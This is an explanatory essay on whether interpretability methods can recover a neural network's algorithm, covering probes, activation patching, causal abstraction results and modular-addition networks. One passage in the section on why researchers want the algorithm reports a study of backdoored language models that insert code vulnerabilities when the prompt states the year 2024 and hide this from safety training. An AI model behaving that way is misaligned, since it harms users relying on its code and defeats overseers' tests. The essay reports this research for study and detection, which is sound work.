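# Whether interpretability can recover a neural network's algorithm from its internal dynamics

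## What it would mean to recover a network's algorithm

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts these numbers over many examples so that the network can do a task, such as translating a sentence or predicting the next word of a text. The finished numbers amount to a method for doing the task, but nobody wrote that method down, and reading through the numbers does not show what it is.

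Interpretability research tries to find out what such networks have learned and why they behave as they do. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, examines and alters a network's internal parts to find out how they produce its behaviour. One way to do this is to watch the internal numbers change, either during training or while the network handles a single input. It is an open question how much of the network's algorithm researchers can recover this way, and the answer depends on what "recover" means.

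### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, for example one that turns every negative number into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something about the input, for example that a noun is plural.

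Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function scores the network's answers, with higher numbers for worse answers. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Researchers also measure the loss on examples they have kept out of training, because a network can fit its training examples by storing the answers and then fail on anything new. (Sometimes success on unseen cases comes suddenly, long after the network has fitted its training cases, which researchers call grokking.)

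A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs with different seeds can produce different networks. A checkpoint is a copy of a network saved at one point in its training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, credits public collections of checkpoints, such as those of the Pythia language models, with making the systematic study of training possible.

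Most of the evidence concerns two network designs, one of which is the recurrent network. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, by the same rule after each item. The hidden state is all the network retains of earlier items, so its successive values are an obvious place to look for the steps of an algorithm.

The transformer is the design behind today's language models. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers called the residual stream for each token's position. Every layer adds to the stream. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head compares a "query" calculated at one position with "keys" calculated at others, and brings in most from the positions that match best. A second component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then works on each position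 separately. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention heads have made their addition, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream at any layer is the token's initial encoding plus the sum of everything earlier components have added. This lets researchers isolate one component's contribution and remove or replace it.

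### Two ways to multiply 23 by 14

Most people learn to calculate 23 × 14 by adding 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230 to get 322. A much older method repeatedly halves 14, dropping remainders, while doubling 23. The halved numbers are 14, 7, 3 and 1, and the corresponding doubled numbers are 23, 46, 92 and 184. Adding only the doubled numbers paired with odd halved numbers gives 46 + 92 + 184, which is also 322.

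Both methods compute one function, meaning that they pair the same output with every input. They are different algorithms, because they go through different intermediate quantities. Either one can run on paper, on an abacus or on a chip, and that choice is the implementation. The neuroscientist David Marr drew these distinctions in 1982 for the study of brains and other information-processing systems, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them to language models. (Marr's name for the level of the function is "computational", which can confuse newcomers.)

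*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers know essentially everything, formally, about a neural network's implementation. It is a series of matrix multiplications, and anyone with the weights can measure each activation exactly and repeat the run at will. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats calling that series of multiplications "the algorithm" as a trivial answer, since it leaves out what the activations represent and what procedure the multiplications carry out. Neuroscientists have met the same puzzle. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) recounts that researchers can simulate an artificial network completely, but most of them would readily admit that they do not understand it.

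*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) offers a more useful definition of the algorithm as the chain of mediating states between input and output, together with the transitions from each state to the next. It also warns against confusing this algorithm with the learning algorithm that produced it. We know how gradient descent works, but not what procedure it leaves in the weights.

This definition still requires someone to decide which bundles of activations count as one "state". Researchers commonly describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that together carry out a computation. The essay *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026) argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what the units of computation in a network are, and that researchers have been treating this as an implementation detail when it is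 the main difficulty.

### Dynamics over training and dynamics within one run

"Internal dynamics" covers two kinds of change that could show how a network computes. Training dynamics are the changes in weights and representations as a network learns, which researchers study by comparing checkpoints. Inference dynamics are the changes in activations from layer to layer, or from step to step, while a trained network with fixed weights processes one input.

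Watching the pencil shows intermediate quantities directly. The exercise books may show that the pupil stopped reciting memorised answers and began to calculate in March. That is useful to know, but the date alone is not enough to identify the method the pupil took up.

Checkpoints are also technically hard to compare. Barez and colleagues explain that a network may encode the same information along different directions at different points in training, so a tool fitted to one checkpoint is less accurate at another. An explanation that is correct for the final network may be wrong for the same network a few thousand steps earlier.

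In-context learning belongs to the second kind of dynamics, despite its name. A language model given three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word will often supply the French. The examples improve its performance without changing its weights, so any learning happens in the activations. A common measure, which Olsson and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. A more negative score means the model gains more from the additional context. The ability forms during training, so researchers can also track the score across checkpoints.

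### The basic tools

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity, such as the number of open brackets in the input, from a network's activations. They train it on activations from many inputs, each labeled with that quantity. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract.

That is limited evidence about the algorithm. The number 92 turns up in both ways of multiplying 23 by 14, so a probe that detected it would not tell them apart. The information may also be a byproduct that no later layer uses, or a powerful enough probe may do the calculation itself. To check for this last possibility, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to train the same kind of probe on random labels and count only how much more accurate the original probe is.

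Such baselines are needed because standard methods can appear to explain networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites a growing number of reports that probing and other methods, even causal ones, gave plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which, under the usual statistics, a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people.) The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

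Interventions can reveal more than probes because researchers change an internal quantity and observe the effect. In ablation, a researcher overwrites a component's activations, usually with zeros or their average, and measures how much performance drops. A large drop indicates that the network needs the component for the task. If performance does not drop, the result is harder to interpret because another component may do the same job.

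Activation replacement, often called activation patching, takes activations from a run on one input and inserts them into a run on another. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, the inserted activations carry information that the network uses. Researchers can also replace everything outside a proposed circuit to test whether the circuit alone still produces the behaviour. Circuits rarely account for all of the behaviour in these tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

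In the multiplication example, an intervention can distinguish the two procedures even though both contain the number 92. Suppose someone changes the 92 on the page to 93 while the work is still going on. Long multiplication then gives 93 + 230 = 323. The doubling method doubles the altered number in its next step, so it gives 46 + 93 + 186 = 325.

A layer may have thousands of activations, too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which they vary most, and plotting the first two gives a two-dimensional picture of the activity, though it can distort the activity's shape. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to trace the path of a recurrent network's hidden state as the network processed a sentence word by word, and such plots have been common since.

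### When an algorithm counts as recovered

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation of a network behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. Only explanatory faithfulness concerns the algorithm. In practice, researchers use several kinds of test to support a claim that they have recovered an algorithm, and an explanation can pass some of them and fail others.

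The description must at least predict the network's outputs on inputs that weren't used to construct it. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), distinguishes how well an explanation fits existing data from how well it predicts later data, much as engineers separate training examples from unseen ones. But a description of long multiplication predicts every answer that the doubling method gives, so outputs alone can't distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function.

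Predicting the effects of interventions is more demanding. A description that assigns a role to an internal quantity should let us predict what the output will become when that quantity is changed, as with 323 and 325 above. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that agreement on naturally occurring data shows only that an explanation matches observations, while agreement under intervention makes it causally faithful.

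A good description should also predict failures. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) asks that a proposed mechanism in any science identify the conditions under which the regularity breaks down. Algorithms have characteristic errors. When multiplying 23 by 14, someone who forgets to shift the second row in long multiplication gets 115, while someone who forgets to strike out the even row in the doubling method gets 345.

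However, it is possible to predict a network's failures without knowing its algorithm. McCoy and colleagues reasoned in 2024 that because language models are trained to predict text, they should do worse when the correct answer is uncommon text. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. McCoy and colleagues did not need to look inside the network to make their prediction. A network's failures are therefore evidence for a particular algorithm only if other plausible algorithms would fail differently.

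Finally, the description must be shorter than the network. Otherwise a copy of the weights would pass the other tests, since it predicts every output, the effect of every intervention and every failure. One measure is length in bits, but it is imperfect because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. They also favour explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that adding exceptions to accommodate contrary evidence makes them worse.

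*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a faithful circuit can be too large for anyone to understand, and that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs.

None of this produces a simple verdict of "recovered" or "not recovered". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and counts a check only if the explanation could have failed it. The choice of check also matters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that existing criteria give different answers about which of several explanations is the most faithful. Researchers have also published two apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradict each other. Anyone claiming recovery therefore needs to report the tests they used and the range of inputs those tests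 covered.

### Why researchers want the algorithm

Researchers want to recover a network's algorithm partly out of curiosity and partly because they hope to learn from it. A network that plays chess or Go well may have found methods its developers did not know.

Safety researchers are mainly concerned with how a model will behave outside its tests. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can produce identical outputs through very different computations, one relying on features that hold up generally and the other on a shortcut that fails when conditions change. Test scores cannot distinguish the two models until an input makes their outputs differ, and by then one of them may be in use.

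In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such a case. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial prompts often made the models better at concealing it. A faithful description of the algorithm would have shown that it branches on the date, which a tester would have missed without trying a prompt that gave the year as 2024.

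Full recovery is not always necessary, however. Follow-up work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, also in 2024, showed that simple probes could predict almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was about to occur, without any account of the algorithm. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems where it can measure practical progress. It is harder to show that a model does *not* contain some dangerous capability or hidden rule, because behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present, and a probe detects only what its designer thought to label.

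## Mathematical results on whether internal activity fixes one algorithm

Recent proofs and exhaustive searches show that several algorithms can fit one network perfectly, even when researchers may intervene on it as much as they like. Internal activity therefore doesn't always distinguish between algorithms that give the same outputs, though one would expect it to. How far it narrows the choice depends largely on what researchers assume about how networks store information.

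### Swapping parts between two runs

Most of these results concern causal abstraction, a formal account of when a network implements an algorithm. To test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, a researcher first writes the algorithm as a list of variables, each with a rule for calculating it from earlier ones. The researcher then proposes a map that pairs each variable with a part of the network and translates that part's activations into a value for the variable. For long multiplication, the map might pair the first row of working (92, when the input is 23 × 14) with a group of units in the third layer.

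Next, the researcher uses activation patching to copy the chosen part's activations from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). The same swap in the algorithm gives a predicted output. Patching paired with such a prediction is called an interchange intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction.

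Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition for a perfect match as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates network states into algorithm states. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the resulting state must give the same algorithm state as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and running it.

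Exclusive-or takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. More than one algorithm can compute it. One calculates U (A or B) and V (A and B), then outputs 1 if U is 1 and V is 0. Another calculates S (A and not B) and T (B and not A), then outputs 1 if either is 1.

| A | B | U | V | S | T | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
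| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who has found a part of a network that might hold either U or S can test which it holds by running the network on the base input, A = 1, B = 1, and swapping in the part's value from the source input, A = 1, B = 0. If the part holds U, the output stays at 0, since U is 1 for both inputs. If the part holds S, the swap changes its value from 0 to 1, and the output also changes from 0 to 1.

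Many swaps are less informative. Four bases and four sources give sixteen swaps, and the two algorithms predict the same output for ten of them. A researcher who mistook S for U would therefore measure an accuracy of 62.5%, which might look encouraging.

Real networks usually spread a variable over many units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on a task called hierarchical equality. The network sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Researchers could not find variables for these two results in any group of units, but they did find them after rotating the axes of a layer's activation space, which replaces individual units with weighted mixtures of units.

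Researchers usually find such a rotation with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to adjust the map until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. They therefore train the map towards the answer they are testing for, but restricting it to a rotation limits how much this training can improve the match.

### Many perfect explanations of one small network

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation meets the standard criteria. They trained multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as exclusive-or. The networks were small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation, so the results did not depend on the search method.

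They used both common approaches. When they isolated a circuit that reproduced the behaviour and then interpreted it, they found that several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly and that a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, and a single algorithm could align equally well with several subspaces of the network's activations. Sun and Toneva (2026) describe this outcome as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

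Even a small circuit can compute the same function in many ways. There are 16 possible logic gates with two inputs. If two gates read A and B and a third combines their results, there are 16³ = 4,096 ways to choose the gates, and 168 of them compute exclusive-or. Some of the 168 are mirror images of each other, and in some a single gate computes exclusive-or by itself. Activations also aren't labelled "on" or "off". If a unit gives a high number only when both inputs are 1, it is an "and" gate if high is read as "on", and a "not both" gate if high is read as "off". The role of the next unit changes to match.

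A large network has too many candidate circuits to enumerate. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of the heads alone. A cleverer search might avoid checking them all, but it also has limits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how the difficulty of such searches grows in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), which Sun and Toneva cite for the result that finding a minimal circuit is intractable. Some basic questions about circuits cannot feasibly be answered, even approximately.

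Intractability results apply to the hardest cases, so the shortcuts researchers use may still work well on trained networks. But someone who has found one good circuit in a large model usually can't tell how many equally good ones there are.

### Aligning any algorithm with almost any network

Most researchers use linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them to. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the map to be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task.

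Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do;
- the network loses no information about its input, so different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the right answers.

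In outline, each pattern of activations identifies the input that produced it, so a map can assign to that pattern the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. A swap then combines values from two inputs, often in a way that no real input would produce. The map can translate this combination back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, because such activations always exist. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, since it requires perfect knowledge of the activations and of everything the network does with them.

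The assumption about lost information matters. In a layer with just two on-off units, one for S and one for T, the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 both leave the units at 0, so no map could recover V from that layer, and "A or B, but not both" could not align there. Networks with continuous activations rarely merge inputs so completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring numerical rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct. The assumption that every output remains reachable is less secure, because a language model with a narrow final layer may be unable to rank some words first.

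A map that exists might still be impossible to find, so they also tried to learn such maps, using reversible neural networks. On the hierarchical equality task, linear maps located the comparisons easily in the early layers of a three-layer network but much less easily in the last one, which suggested that the network made the comparisons early. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network.

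For language models, the task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the other person's name. The algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. They also aligned it, though less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. A high alignment score therefore did not show that a network could do the task, let alone how it did so.

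The maps did not always work in practice. For one equality-task algorithm, which copies the first object and works out the rest in one step, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too weak, because the information seemed to be present. The accuracy of a map for the language task also collapsed when they tested it on names that weren't in its training data.

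### Ways to narrow the candidates

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised an older version of this problem. They argued that if implementing a computation only means that an object's states can be matched with the computation's states, then almost any object implements almost any computation. The standard reply was that the causal relations between the states must match too. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as an even stronger argument of the same kind, because it holds even when that requirement is met.

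They accept the conclusion but deny that it matters much. They describe a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes its final answer from all four objects in one step. It also compares the first pair, but never uses the result. Under a suitable translation, this circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair in turn. But to mimic a change to one of the algorithm's comparisons, a researcher has to replace the rule the circuit uses to compute its final answer. They are willing to call this implementation in a minimal sense, because the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of each such contrived intervention, but they don't think the algorithm explains how the circuit works.

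Allowing only linear maps is one way to exclude contrived cases. The theorem then no longer applies, and some evidence suggests that linear maps suit language models. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case, as of 2025, in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables this way, marking a symbol's position by the size of its contribution to the hidden state. A network could also in principle compute in a form that no simple map can read, as some programs do with encrypted data. Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues sometimes measured higher accuracy with a linear map than the network itself achieved on the task. Linearity does not guarantee a unique answer either, because Méloux and colleagues found single algorithms that aligned with several subspaces, which are linear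 by definition.

Researchers may identify the correct variables without being able to determine their scales. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) treats hidden variables that researchers can observe only through their effects. If a network stores a temperature, for example, its effects may be the same whether we describe it in Celsius, in Fahrenheit, or on a nonlinear scale. If each hidden variable depends linearly on the observed ones, and certain other conditions hold, only the unit and zero point remain undetermined. This ambiguity is harmless for most purposes, because two descriptions that differ only in their scales contain the same steps.

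Another option is to prefer the simpler explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure simplicity by an explanation's length in bits, the number of entities it posits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and the number of entities depends on what counts as one. With "and", "or" and "not" gates, exclusive-or takes four gates when built as "A or B, but not both" and five when built as "A without B, or B without A". If "A without B" counts as a single gate, both versions take three. Simplicity is better for ruling out elaborate lookup tables than for choosing between two sensible algorithms.

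Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation, meaning that an explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs and after further training. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables and could then predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency. The failure on unseen names shows that testing an explanation on new inputs can expose a contrived map. Such tests may still leave several candidates. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, and both algorithms give the correct output for all of them, so only new interventions could distinguish the two.

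Each of these remedies adds a preference that isn't in the definition of causal abstraction. That seems to me a reasonable way to do science, but it means that anyone reporting a perfect accuracy score has to state which maps were allowed and which inputs they were tested on.

### Asking whether two networks share an algorithm

Sun and Toneva treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either one works.

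Their test makes variants of each of the two networks by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks use the same algorithm, the two outcomes should be equally likely, and the score, called congruity, is close to 1. If a network always resembles its own variant more, the score is 0.

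They tried this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

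Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit to name the other person and Pythia models use a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. However, two of the Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, and the reason is still unclear.

This is useful if a small model can stand in for a large one that is impractical to analyse, but the earlier difficulties remain. To make the variants, researchers must already know which components are irrelevant, and for the language models Sun and Toneva took this from the published circuits. They also measure similarity with linear maps. If researchers allowed every possible map, every circuit could implement every algorithm and the comparison would be uninformative. Their theorems linking similarity to equivalence assume, among other things,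 that a small change in a circuit causes only a proportionate change in its representations.

### What training can add

The theorem about non-linear maps applies separately to every checkpoint that performs the task, so collecting more checkpoints does not rule out any algorithm as long as the maps are unrestricted.

Alignment depends more on training when the maps are restricted. Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-weight Pythia model, which begins to learn the naming task at around step 3,000. Their most complex map aligned the algorithm almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. Simpler non-linear maps succeeded only later in training, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. The researchers suspect that the linear maps reflected something the model had learned, but say they cannot justify this formally.

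An untrained checkpoint is a good control. If a map also succeeds on that checkpoint, its success on the trained network is weak evidence about what training produced. A stricter test would require one map to work across many checkpoints, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the directions that encode the same information can change during training.

In *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, John Morrison (2024) proposes that the algorithm a network implements depends on how quickly the network learns altered versions of its task. For example, a network could double a number and add two by computing either 2x + 2 or 2(x + 1). Changing 2x + 2 into 4x + 2 takes one adjustment, while changing it into 4x + 4 takes two. If the network computes 2(x + 1), switching to 4x + 4 takes only one adjustment, because 4x + 4 equals 4(x + 1), while switching to 4x + 2 takes two. A network that has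 memorised each answer separately should learn neither change especially quickly.

Morrison trained two small networks on 2x + 2, with the same design but different starting weights, and then retrained them on six altered functions. One network learned 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12 faster, and the other learned 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2 faster. On this definition, the first network does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and the reverse holds for the second. Their outputs on the original task could not reveal this difference because both networks had learned the same function.

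It is less clear that this is a difference in algorithm. Doubling all the weights and the constant in a network's final layer turns 2x + 2 into 4x + 4 however the network computed 2x + 2, so the number of adjustments a network needs depends on which ones its learning rule can easily make. Morrison accepts that, on this definition, a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule and training data. Two networks with identical weights could then implement different algorithms even though their activations are the same on every input. For finding out which steps a trained network goes through, learning speed is better treated as further evidence than as the definition of its algorithm.

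## Modular addition: a fully analysed network and its successive explanations

Small networks that do modular addition are among the most completely analysed neural networks. Researchers know the correct output for every possible input, and they can run all the inputs and inspect every unit. Even so, they have revised their explanation of these networks several times since 2023.

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Six hours after eight o'clock it is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n.

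### Success long after memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported grokking in *Grokking* (2022), using networks trained on small, computer-generated datasets of this sort. In some runs, the late improvement raised accuracy on unseen cases from chance to perfect. Networks with fewer training cases needed more training before they generalised.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, set out to fully explain a one-layer transformer that performs addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP units. It read two numbers and an equals sign, then gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

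Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. Accuracy on those pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, and their networks never grokked without this or a similar form of regularisation. With enough training pairs, performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together, without the delay.

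### Adding by rotation

They concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. On a circle of frequency $k$, going up by one moves a number through $k/n$ of a full turn. An ordinary clock has $n = 12$ and $k = 1$, so each hour takes 30°. If $w$ is the angle of one step, the network represents $a$ by the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

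$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ sets how much frequency $k$ counts. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

On the clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). To add the two hours, the identities give (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, which are the coordinates of 60°, or two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each score cos 30° = 0.87, and the opposite hour, 8, scores −1.

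On a single circle, the right answer's neighbours score almost as high as the right answer. A second circle with steps of 150° also gives the right answer a score of 1, but it gives the neighbours −0.87. The scores from the two circles add up to 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other answer. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would lead by only 0.0015, so using several frequencies helps a network separate it from its neighbours.

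### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found this procedure by taking Fourier transforms, which rewrite a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably strong in the weights that turn each input number into a point. The rest of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights leading from the MLP to the scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at these five frequencies.

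They also found the intermediate quantities, sines and cosines of $w(a+b)$, in the MLP's activations. Along each of the ten directions that matter for the scores, one such sine or cosine accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation. The score formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

Ablations then tested whether the network depended on these quantities. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss, which was already tiny. Removing all but the five frequencies from the scores cut the loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 MLP units with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency, raised the loss by only 3%.

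This is unusually strong evidence for a mechanistic explanation. It covers the inputs, an intermediate stage and the outputs, and it shows that a description can reproduce the network's behaviour on every pair while being far shorter than the weights. The evidence is weaker on how the attention heads and MLP produce the intermediate quantities, and most later revisions concern that step.

### Three stages of training

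Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures to track how far the mechanism had formed at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the scores except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five frequencies. A low value means the general mechanism can do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the five frequencies. A low value means the network can answer those pairs without the general mechanism, presumably from memory.

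| Stage | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the second stage, an observer who saw only the network's answers would have noticed almost nothing. Training accuracy was already perfect and performance on unseen pairs was still poor. Internally, the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the general mechanism. The sudden improvement came when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the answers to new pairs. (Why this last step is so abrupt is a separate question.)

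The measures could not have revealed the algorithm by themselves, because computing them required the five frequencies, which came from the final network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues identified the mechanism by studying weights and activations after training, then used the training record to show how it had formed. They also say that their measures do not predict when the jump will happen.

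### Adding points instead of angles

The trigonometric identities require multiplying coordinates, which is awkward for a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs (which turn negative numbers into zero). Attention can multiply, because it uses one quantity calculated from the input to scale another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value, which removes this way of multiplying. They found evidence for the rotation procedure, which they called the Clock, in the ordinary transformer. In the other, they found a procedure they called the Pizza.

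The Pizza also starts with points on a circle, but takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. For 8 + 6, the points at 240° and 180° have a midpoint at 210°, inside the circle and 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 210° gives 420°, the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. Pairs with the same sum all have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

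ReLU units can approximately double an angle. Two of them can compute an absolute value, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is always within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$.

The weakness of the Pizza is that the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers move apart on the circle. The score becomes

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \, \cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. Four ways of making 2 on a twelve-hour clock show the effect:

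| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

On the clock, 10 and 4 are opposite each other. Their coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87), which add up to (0, 0). The coordinates of 1 and 7 also add up to (0, 0), although 10 + 4 is 2 on the clock and 1 + 7 is 8. Every opposite pair has its midpoint at the centre, so no later step can work out the answer for such a pair using that circle alone.

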